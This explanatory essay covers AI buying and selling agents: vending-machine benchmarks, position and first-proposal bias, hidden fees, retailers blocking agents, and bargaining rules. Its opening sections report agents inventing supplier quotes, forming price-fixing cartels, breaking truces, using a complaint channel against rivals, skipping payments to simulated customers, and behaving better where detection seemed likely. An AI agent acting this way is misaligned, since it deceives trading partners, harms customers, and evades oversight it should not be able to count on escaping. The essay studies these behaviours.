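The lies to suppliers were often specific and sometimes worked. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it had also ordered from competitors. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's input at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

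Agents also deceived each other. In the July games, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15 and then charged $2.14, according to the Ukrainian article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the agents' "management" and demanded a penalty for Opus. The management address sent every agent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. Across all the runs, Opus broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic.

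### Exploiting a formula and deceiving a supplier

The agents that bought on day 0 misled nobody, because every team could read the formula and the suppliers sold at the prices it gave. Deep Maize's blocking order was closer to a bluff, since the agent requested goods it intended to decline, but the rules allowed this and set a penalty for it.

An invented quote gets the supplier to lower its price by making it believe something false, rather than by exploiting a flaw in a pricing formula. An agent that refuses a justified refund keeps money that belongs to a customer. In a real shop, either act could expose the owner to legal claims, even if the agent's instructions allow it.

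Price-fixing is generally illegal in real markets, but the simulation seems to tolerate it. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and that nothing indicated price coordination was against the rules. It then raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. Fable 5 first rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the conduct than on how harmful it is.

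The closest parallel to the day-0 formula appeared in November 2026. According to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper about the benchmark that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). An agent that had the actual numbers could calculate the most profitable price, much as the TAC teams calculated the best day to buy.

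However, Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Recognising the test did not help it, perhaps because it remembered only the form of the demand model.

### The prompt or the model

The prompts in these simulations strongly emphasize profit. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it takes. *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, describes an Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Fish and colleagues had already found that much subtler wording changes could shift prices.

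In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's office in 2025. Its prompt was milder and told it to generate profits by stocking popular products. The agent had nearly the opposite weakness, since customers talked it into giving things away. But it was also an older model, so the prompt may not explain the difference.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models in the same games behaved differently. In the June games, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Lying also wasn't necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and its average final balance was $15,515, higher than any model's in the table.

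The agents invented quotes and formed cartels without being told to, but their prompts gave them a strong reason to look for such tactics. Measuring how much the prompts mattered would require running the same model with different prompts. A useful version would keep the profit goal but add that the agent must deal honestly with suppliers and customers.

Knowing they were in a simulation also affected how some agents behaved. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. An agent that reasons this way might treat real customers better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. If an agent behaves well only to avoid penalties, it might behave worse where it expects none.

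Tests with real customers have barely begun. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents run their own businesses in the real world. None of the businesses on display in December 2026 had made more than four sales, and all were losing money.

### Changing the rules when agents can write anything

The TAC organisers knew every kind of move an agent could make, because each message had a fixed form. Kiekintveld and colleagues could therefore reduce the day-0 problem to a choice between six order sizes and simulate the results. Even so, the revised rules failed in 2004. A vending agent, by contrast, can write anything to anyone, so nobody can list its moves in advance.

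Some of the old approach still works, because a designer can stop the agent from making certain decisions. If the payment system automatically refunded customers for faulty goods, the agent could not refuse. A supplier that ignored claims about competitors' prices would lose nothing to invented quotes. Market-Bench's program already handles overspending this way by rejecting any bid that an agent can't pay for.

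Removing the agents' email would prevent explicit price agreements, but the pricing experiments show that prices can stay high without messages. Removing email would also stop agents from trading with one another, and those trades may benefit the agents and their customers.

New rules can also give agents new tactics. Andon Labs gave agents a way to report unfair behaviour, and Sol used it to demand that management punish Opus for undercutting a price floor that Sol had broken first. Deep Maize similarly used suppliers' counter-offers, which were meant to help buyers, to block other buyers.

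Enforcement also affects whether agents break rules. Management never punished anyone in the July games, so breaking a rule carried little risk. Opus 4.8's refusal to collude suggests that the prospect of a penalty deters at least some models. Only external enforcement reduced collusion in the two-product market described earlier.

Testing a new rule in advance is expensive. A simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The storage-charge study used 2,670 games, and that many such runs would cost about $280,000 with Sol or $2.2 million with Astra. The results might also become outdated quickly. Opus 5 took part in price-fixing in every Arena game in July, but two months later its successor, Opus 5.5, took part in none.

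## The advantage of being first or listed first

The TAC agents rushed to order on day 0 because the cheapest parts went to whoever reached the suppliers first. A seller can also benefit from adopting a better pricing program before its rivals do, or from having its offer be the first one a buyer sees.

IBM's researchers measured the gain from a better program. They didn't need to study the order in which buyers see offers, because the buyers in their model always took the cheapest offer they knew of. Language-model buyers don't always take the cheapest, and experiments since 2025 have found that many favour the offer that arrives first, or the one in a particular place on the page.

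### A head start with a better program

In the price-war simulations, a lone myoptimal seller did well among derivative followers, but all sellers earned less once everyone had switched. Kephart and colleagues also measured a case in between, where four of the five sellers were myoptimal. Sellers had no costs, half of the buyers compared all prices, and a perfect cartel would have earned 0.05 per seller. The simulations always set one seller against four, so there are no figures for two or three myoptimal sellers.

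| Myoptimal sellers out of five | Profit of each myoptimal seller | Profit of each derivative follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0387 |
| 1 | 0.0690 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.0361 | 0.0136 |
| 5 | 0.0337 | – |

The first seller to switch from derivative following raises its profit by 78%. Once four have switched, each of them earns less than it did before anyone switched, but the last derivative follower can still more than double its profit by switching too.

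The first seller can gain without seeing rivals' prices. A single seller using the game-theoretic rule, which ignores those prices, earned 0.0536 among four derivative followers.

Language-model sellers show something similar. The Munich D-S-25 agent earned far more than algorithms that were still learning, but it lost this advantage against a copy of itself.

### Why a shopbot ignores the order of offers

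DealPilot, the shopbot in the Harry Potter example, sorted offers from cheapest to most expensive, so the cheapest bookseller would have appeared at the top even if its quote arrived last. Shoppers who browse by hand tend to favour whatever is at the top of a page, so one would expect software to remove the advantage of being listed first.

However, a program can only sort offers that come in the same form. If a buyer wants a restaurant with live music and free parking, an agent may have to ask several restaurants and compare their answers. Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market to test whether language models can do this.

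### Customers and businesses in Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses and writes to some of them. Their service agents answer its questions and send order proposals listing items and prices, and the assistant pays for one. At the start, the assistant doesn't know which businesses can meet the customer's request or what they charge, and the service agents don't know the customer's budget or preferences.

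The researchers used a small market with 33 customers and 99 businesses and a larger one with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items, such as a plate of crispy flautas, and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacks any of these is worthless to the customer:

*utility = value × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer's items cost $11 on average, the value is $22. A $10 order from a restaurant that meets every requirement then has a utility of $12, and a $9 order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wants has a utility of −$9. Consumer welfare is the total utility of all completed purchases.

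Assistants searched in one of two ways. Under perfect search, they received the three businesses that best matched the request. Under lexical search, they wrote their own queries and received pages of ten results, matched by menu items. The researchers compared both with four simple rules that need no agents:

- choose at random among businesses that sell the right items;
- choose the cheapest of those businesses, whatever its amenities;
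- choose at random among businesses with the right items and amenities;
- choose the cheapest business with the right items and amenities, which gives the maximum welfare.

Even with lexical search, all six commercial models beat both rules that ignore amenities, so talking to the businesses helped. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum. Open models varied more. With restaurants, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b did better than GPT-4o under both kinds of search, while Alibaba's Qwen3-14b often stopped before paying or bought far too much.

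### Longer lists and worse purchases

*Magentic Marketplace* raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, since software should be able to consider many more options than a person. Welfare fell for every model. The table gives approximate figures from Microsoft's own summary of the paper for the larger restaurant market, where the maximum welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
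|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The exact decline was 65.4% for Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 and 4.3% for GPT-4o, the smallest of all.

Most of the added results offered no real choice, though the researchers call the effect a paradox of choice. The market contains three businesses per customer, each generated from that customer's order, so most businesses in a list of 100 can't fill a given customer's order. GPT-5 came close to the maximum with three results, which suggests that the right businesses were already at the top and that an agent would have lost little by ignoring the rest.

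Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent 5 to 10 messages per customer, Sonnet 4 sent 10 to 15, and GPT-5 sent up to about 40. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, which took more than 110 messages, and its purchases still got worse.

The researchers suspect that the agents' habit of accepting early proposals explains part of the decline. An agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first. This could explain Gemini's result, but it fits Sonnet 4 less well. Sonnet 4 wrote to few businesses and often picked ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted, which caused much of its loss before any proposal arrived.

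### The first proposal usually wins

The researchers measured the preference for early proposals by recording whether an assistant paid for the first, second or third proposal it received. If order didn't matter, the assistant would pay for each about a third of the time.

| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
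| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

*First-proposal bias* is a buyer agent's tendency to accept the first offer it receives, whatever its quality. Researchers report that responding first gives an advantage of 10 to 30 times. The smallest advantage they found was 4.5 times, with GPT-4.1 and contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third won 13.3%. They conclude that a business would gain more from answering faster than from improving its offer.

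That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The paper mentions no difference in quality between early and late proposals, and a companion test of list positions used three identical businesses. If the proposals were equally good, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first one. The samples also seem small. All of these rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model.

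With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved higher welfare than a rule that chooses at random among suitable businesses. An agent that always accepted the first suitable proposal would do only about as well as that rule, so both models must have compared prices at least some of the time, perhaps by asking about them before any formal proposal arrived. A better test would make the second or third proposal cheaper and measure how large the saving has to be before the agent waits for it.

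A business's place in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of the three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it was listed. Qwen3-4B favoured the one listed last.

### A product's place on the page

Position matters much more when an agent buys directly from a page of products. In the Columbia University study *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop in a mock online store. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, badges, and details such as price and rating, and collected almost 4,000 choices per model.

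Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product more often when it was in the middle of the top row than when it was in the top left corner, the first place on the page. It chose the product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving the product from the bottom right corner to the top left gave only half that increase.

The table expresses each effect as a price change. A positive figure is how much a seller could raise its price without losing customers, and a negative figure is how much it would have to cut its price to keep them. The figures for ratings and the sponsored label follow from the study's coefficients.

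| Change to a product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | about +100% | about +100% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the store | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Sellers who advertise often buy a place near the top and get the sponsored label with it. With Claude and GPT-4.1, the gain from the better place is far larger than the loss from the label. With Gemini, the label cancels most of the gain, since the combined effect is 1.17 × 0.89, or about 1.04.

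Rewriting a product's description had a smaller effect. When another language model improved one product's description, the product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, but the change was not significant in three quarters of the cases.

The agents also favoured certain positions when they received the products as a ranked list without a page or pictures. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on the list and Gemini the third. Preferences also changed between versions of a model, so an update can shift sales from one seller to another even if neither seller changes anything.

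Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two models showed a clear position bias only in the Columbia store. One difference is that Microsoft's assistants used the list only to decide whom to contact. Another is that they chose among three identical businesses, while the models in the Columbia store chose among eight products that differed in several ways.

### Newer tests of position

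Experiments from 2026 suggest that position matters most when an agent has trouble comparing the options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures the value of first place when comparison is easy. The researchers showed agents two identical products. When the prices were equal, every model nearly always chose the first one. The researchers then raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time.

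For price-sensitive models such as GPT-4o, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones. For GPT-4o mini, it was worth 14%, or $18. Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B still preferred the first product when it cost 80% more.

A value of 3.2% is much smaller than the doubling of price in the Columbia store. The two studies used different models and layouts, but the task probably matters too. Even a small price difference shows which of two otherwise identical products is the better buy, but when eight products differ in price, rating and number of reviews, none may be clearly best. Buecheler and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of all their tests of sales phrases, and in about 65% of those where the phrase gave it little reason to prefer either product.

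*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, on 3,600 choices between hotel rooms in New York. Each model made every choice twice, the second time with the hotels in a different order. Five small open models chose the hotel listed first 88 to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had also ignored price in the headphone test.

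The other 23 models responded to the hotels themselves, though some still favoured one position. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the first hotel 80.7% of the time, while several Qwen3 models chose it only about 20% of the time, favouring the later one. More capable models generally chose more consistently, but they disagreed on how much quality is worth.

The effect of position also depends on how long a model reasons. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do, and a low rank had less effect on whether they inspected a product. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected which product they chose mainly at low reasoning effort. GPT-5's steep decline in Microsoft's market also occurred with minimal reasoning,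 so it may overstate the problem for agents that reason longer.

All three newer studies gave the agent a complete list, so they don't show whether newer models would wait for a second proposal. The evidence for first-proposal bias still comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

### Getting the buyer to compare

The fastest seller can have an advantage in both classical markets and markets of language-model agents, but for different reasons. IBM's fastest pricebot won customers by offering a lower price, and it earned the most. Kephart and colleagues worried about where this would lead, since a dozen booksellers constantly checking one another's prices through a shopbot might send it more than a billion requests a day. A business that answers a language-model buyer first can win even with a worse offer because the buyer doesn't wait for a better one, so the remedy has to change how the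 buyer chooses.

An auction suggested in the IBM survey would still help. When a buyer showed interest in a book, the sellers would bid against one another, and the lowest bidder would have to sell at the price it bid. A seller would gain nothing by answering first, provided it bid before the auction closed. A marketplace for language-model agents could similarly hold all proposals until a deadline and then deliver them together.

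How much a buyer saves by waiting for all the proposals depends on how widely prices vary. Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $11 on average, with a standard deviation of $2. If prices follow a bell curve, the cheapest of the three will charge about $9.30 on average, so waiting saves about $1.70. Waiting saves nothing if the buyer contacted only one suitable restaurant. A buyer that waits also receives the proposals as a list, so if it has a position bias, it may take the one at the top.

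Shuffling the list would be fairer to sellers, since each would get the favoured place equally often, but it does little for the buyer. An agent that always takes the first of eight products would choose each of them one time in eight, including the most expensive. Shuffling can also hide the position bias, because an agent that ignores the products will then appear to rate them all equally.

Sorting the list by price would help the buyer more, at least if the products are alike and the agent favours the top of the list, because the agent's bias would then lead it to the cheapest offer. But the platform decides the order, and it may prefer to sell the top place. Kireyev points out that whoever orders the list controls nearly all the bookings of the five models that always choose the first hotel.

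Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped in the Columbia store. Adding an instruction to put price first made the agents more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained. Letting the agent reason for longer looks more promising, given Wadi and Ma's results, though it raises the cost of running the agent for each purchase. An agent could also choose twice with the offers in a different order, as Kireyev's models did, and look more closely whenever its answer changes.

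When the customer's wishes are precise enough, the agent doesn't need to make the final comparison. In Microsoft's market, the difficult part is finding out what each restaurant offers and charges. After that, an ordinary program could calculate the utility of every proposal and choose the highest, as a shopbot would. This wouldn't work for a customer who asked for somewhere lively but not too loud, because there is no formula for how much that is worth.

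## Sellers that hide prices or shut agents out

Sorting offers by price helps a buyer only if the listed prices are the ones the buyer will pay. Once shopbots made listed prices easy to compare, some online shops moved much of their price into shipping charges and extras. Others blocked shopbots from reading their pages. Sellers can use both tactics against language-model agents.

### A low price with a high shipping fee

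Suppose two shops sell the same memory module, which costs each of them $50 including delivery. Shop A charges $58 with free shipping. Shop B lists the module at $40 and adds $22 for shipping at checkout, a total of $62. A shopbot that sorts by listed price puts B first. Buyers who choose the top result pay $4 more than they would at A, and B earns $12 per sale.

With a shopbot, B's low listed price attracts nearly every buyer, but it would attract few if buyers seldom compared prices. If the shopbot sorted by total price instead, the two shops would undercut each other until the total was close to $50. Easy comparison removes the profit from whatever the shopbot compares, so sellers have a reason to charge for something it doesn't compare.

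Hidden fees don't guarantee a profit, however. If shop A lists $39 plus a $22 fee, shop B can list $38 plus $22, and they can keep undercutting each other until the total is about $50 anyway. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, explain why the undercutting may stop sooner when shops sell optional extras. A lower listed price mainly attracts bargain hunters, who don't buy the extras.

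Suppose both shops now list the $50 module at $45 and offer an upgrade for $25 that costs them $5. A customer who upgrades earns the shop $15, and one who doesn't costs it $5. If half of them upgrade, the average profit is $5 per customer. Now one shop considers a price of $44:

- If the new customers are like the old ones, each earns the shop $4 on average, so the cut can pay.
- If the new customers are all bargain hunters, the shop loses $6 on each. Neither shop cuts its price, and both keep their profit.

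### Memory modules on Pricewatch

Ellison and Ellison studied Pricewatch, a price search engine on which dozens of small shops sold computer parts. It listed twelve offers per page, cheapest first. They recorded prices every hour for a year in four categories of memory module and obtained sales and cost figures from a firm that sold these modules, each in three qualities, on two websites.

For the firm's cheapest modules, the price elasticity was −20 or stronger, so a 1% price increase cut sales by about 20% or more. By the standard formula, a shop that sold only this product would earn a margin of about 5% of the price. Ellison and Ellison put the figure for such a shop at 3 to 6%, but the firm's average markup on memory modules was about 12%.

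Much of the explanation is that a low price on the basic module also increased sales of the medium and high-quality ones. Shoppers could not search Pricewatch for a decent module with reasonable shipping, returns and warranty, so they used it to find a few cheap shops and then looked around there. One shop, Tufshop, sent buyers of its basic module to a page where they had to untick several preselected upgrades. The next page offered faster shipping for up to $45.96 extra. Other shops gave no warranty and charged 20% for returns, or honoured the listed price only by telephone.

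Pricewatch changed its rules several times in response. At first it ignored shipping, and it was fairly common for a shop to list a module at $1 and add $40 at checkout. Pricewatch then required every shop to offer ground shipping for at most $11 and displayed the charges. Some shops left the shipping column blank, and one warned that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Finally, Pricewatch made shops report the charge and sorted listings by the total price with shipping. This appears to have worked for ground shipping, but buyers who wanted faster delivery still had to search each shop.

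DealTime, a shopbot that Kephart and Greenwald describe, also counted shipping when it looked for the cheapest way to buy several items. A classical shopbot could include a hidden charge in its comparison once its designers knew about the charge and had a figure for it, but it couldn't read a returns policy.

### Do language-model shoppers find the full price?

Unlike Pricewatch, a language-model agent can read each shop's terms, untick the extras and add up the total. It also doesn't get tired, which should make some forms of obfuscation useless. In Ellison and Wolitzky's *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation*, a shop can gain by wasting a buyer's time if each further minute of searching bothers the buyer more than the last, because the buyer is then less willing to visit another shop. An agent has much less reason to give up after a slow visit, although the agents in Magentic Marketplace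 made worse purchases when they had longer lists to choose from.

Few experiments measure how often language-model shoppers work out the full price. Several from 2025 test whether these agents avoid deceptive page designs, often called dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (2025) covers fees that appear only at checkout, items the site adds automatically and preselected extras. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), one shop adds an extra product to the cart during checkout. An agent passes such a test by avoiding one trick on one site, which is easier than comparing total prices across several shops. The obstacles in *DECEPTICON* also always leave the agent a way around them, which a real seller might not do.

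*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gives more direct evidence on fees from a simulated car-rental market. Language models play 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charge about $70 a day for a car that costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees in a twenty-clause agreement. They charge up to $15 if the renter returns the car without refuelling, and up to $12 for a pre-selected add-on that the renter can cancel online before a deadline. A renter who avoids both fees costs the seller about $10, much like the bargain hunters on Pricewatch.

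Before running the market, Huang and Xiao measured how often renters cancelled the add-on in time.

| Help available to the renter | Cancelled in time |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Assistant that gives advice and reminders | 93% |
| Assistant that may also cancel the add-on itself | 97% |
| Assistant, but the seller accepts cancellations only by phone | at most 13% |

Without help, the simulated renters opened some seller's fine print on 82.5% of days. Huang and Xiao cite tracking data in which only 0.1 to 1% of human shoppers opened a software licence. The experiment supports the idea that language models will read what people skip. But the renters' main problem was that they read the terms and then failed to act, so an agent that reads a fee clause may still pay the fee. The assistant could not refuel the car, and renters with an assistant that could cancel for them refuelled slightly less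 often than those without one (67% of the time against 72%).

### How the sellers responded

Huang and Xiao then gave half of the renters an assistant and ran 30 markets. When the sellers' terms were fixed, an assistant that could cancel saved its user $13.70 a day. When the sellers could change their terms, the saving fell to $8.70. The sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 and lowered the fees, which recovered roughly half of the lost fee revenue. Of the remaining saving, $3.70 was unrelated to hidden prices and arose because renters without an assistant sometimes failed to book a car and had to pay $120 for taxis.

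Economists have warned that assistants could harm people who don't have one. If assisted customers stop paying the fees, sellers raise the main price for everyone, and customers without assistants pay both the higher price and the fees. Huang and Xiao forecast that this would cost them $3.60 a day, using simple rules instead of language models. In the language-model markets, the cost was $0.38 a day, too small to distinguish from zero, partly because sellers that dropped a fee dropped it for all their customers.

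Requiring customers to cancel by phone would have stopped nearly all of the assistants, but on average only about one seller in eighteen obstructed cancellation in any way. Sellers that listed both fees openly and didn't obstruct cancellation could display a badge, which renters valued at about $6.50. The badge is valuable only if customers take it into account. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read the terms, half of the sellers obstructed cancellation. Real customers who seldom read terms may be more like these programs than the original renters, so the sellers' honesty toward those renters is weak evidence about real shops.

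The sellers' behaviour also depended on their language model. When Huang and Xiao replaced it with a model from another family, sellers charged no fees 87% of the time. A firm that chooses its own pricing agent could choose one that still charges fees.

Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment with real purchases, by Benjamin Lu and three co-authors, in which a tool that showed shoppers the full price eliminated most of the overcharge from fees revealed late in the purchase. The experiment tested the benefit to individual users, so it can't show how sellers would respond if most customers had such a tool.

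Agents make it harder for sellers to profit from small print and forgotten deadlines, at least when the agents have permission to act. But sellers can replace fees that depend on people getting tired with steps that software can't complete. They can also exploit agents' weaknesses, for instance by putting false claims or hidden instructions in a listing. A seller that controls its own website can block agents entirely.

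### Why CD shops blocked BargainFinder

In 1995, Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder, a shopbot that requested CD prices from a number of online shops. Several of the shops soon blocked it. A shop that noticed rapid, repeated requests from one internet address could stop answering that address.

The shops had an obvious motive to refuse BargainFinder's queries. It compared CDs by price, so a shop that was rarely the cheapest would lose customers by answering. This motive is strongest if one shop is the cheapest for most albums. If different shops are cheapest for different albums, each can win some customers through the agent. Many sellers cooperated with uVision, a similar agent for computer products.

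Some people doubted that sellers could keep blocking agents. *Article on Electronic Commerce with a few too many assumptions*, an August 1996 message to the cypherpunks mailing list, asked whether CD shops would have any choice once anonymity tools made agents hard to recognise.

### Which retailers admit agents in late 2026

Large retailers have adopted very different policies on outside shopping agents (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026; Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026).

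| Company | Policy |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents and builds its own |
| Shopify, which runs online shops for other firms | Admits Meta's Muse |
| QVC | Allows an agent to handle the whole order, including payment |
| Tapestry | Offers its goods through Google's AI services, but agents can't check out on its own site |
| Walmart | Sells inside Google's Gemini, where its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket |

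Amazon has increased its restrictions on agents in steps. In November 2025 it changed its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not access. According to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*, ChatGPT could then no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices or reviews. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, which placed about half of the agent orders on Forter's network. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

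Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had already complained that agents often display wrong prices and delivery estimates (Fortune, 2025). These risks are real, but Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature also uses an agent to buy from other retailers' sites. Some of those retailers told The Information that Amazon had shown shoppers out-of-date product information. Amazon says retailers can opt out.

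Goswami points to a commercial motive, since Amazon can show human visitors advertisements and offer them add-ons. The Pricewatch shops were in a similar position. A shop that lists a module below cost and relies on upgrades loses money when an agent buys only the module. The business model that makes obfuscation profitable can therefore also give a shop a reason to exclude agents, even if its prices compare well. The CD shops' motive was narrower, because BargainFinder threatened mainly those that charged more than their rivals.

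### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has also tried to keep an agent out through the courts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the browser's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

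Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused that order the same month and overturned it on 4 August.

The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and only uses the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably had not broken either law.

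On 10 September the appeals court rejected another request by Amazon to bar Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The underlying case went back to the district court.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon blocked Muse less than two months later. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. An agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers, as BargainFinder did, might also fare worse under the same law. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the shoppers themselves.

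### What blocking costs

For now, a retailer loses few orders by blocking agents, because agents place few. Many people also use AI to choose a product and then buy it themselves. According to PYMNTS, 59.7% of US consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. If agents placed a large share of orders, blocking them would lose the retailer many sales, unless its own agent kept those customers.

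The cost to a buyer depends on which shop is missing. Suppose five shops sell a product, and their prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2. If one of them, chosen at random, blocks the agent, the lowest price the agent can find rises by about 27 cents on average. If the cheapest shop blocks it, the average increase is about $1.34. The buyer won't notice either loss unless the agent reports which shops it could not check.

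## Bargaining between two agents

When a seller does admit an agent, the price may be negotiable. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent then have to agree on how to divide the surplus, usually without knowing each other's reservation price. In the 1990s, researchers wrote simple rules for how fast a program should concede. More recently, several large experiments have had language models haggle with one another and with people.

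The classical advice to open high and be patient still works for language-model agents. But some models accept prices worse than their own limit, which the classical rules made impossible.

### A rule for making concessions

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, set out a range of tactics for making offers and counter-offers. In the best-known tactics, the offer depends only on time:

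*offer = opening + (limit − opening) × (round / last round)^k*

Suppose a buyer opens at 50, will pay at most 100 and has ten rounds. In round five, half the time has gone, and the exponent *k* determines how far the buyer has moved:

- With *k* = 2, it has moved 0.5² = 25% of the way to its limit, so it offers 62.5.
- With *k* = 0.5, it has moved √0.5 = 71% of the way, so it offers 85.4.

Both buyers offer 100 in round ten, and neither ever offers more. Researchers call agents that concede slowly *Boulware* agents, after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to move. They call agents that concede quickly *Conceders*.

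Now suppose the seller uses the same rule, opens at 110 and will accept no less than 60, so the surplus is 40. If offers move smoothly and the two sides trade as soon as their offers meet, the results are as follows.

| Buyer | Seller | Price | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 80.0 | 7.7 |
| Fast | Slow | 89.8 | 6.3 |
| Slow | Fast | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| Fast | Fast | 80.0 | 3.6 |

Each side gets a better price by conceding slowly, whatever the other does. When both concede slowly, they reach the same price as two fast conceders but take twice as long.

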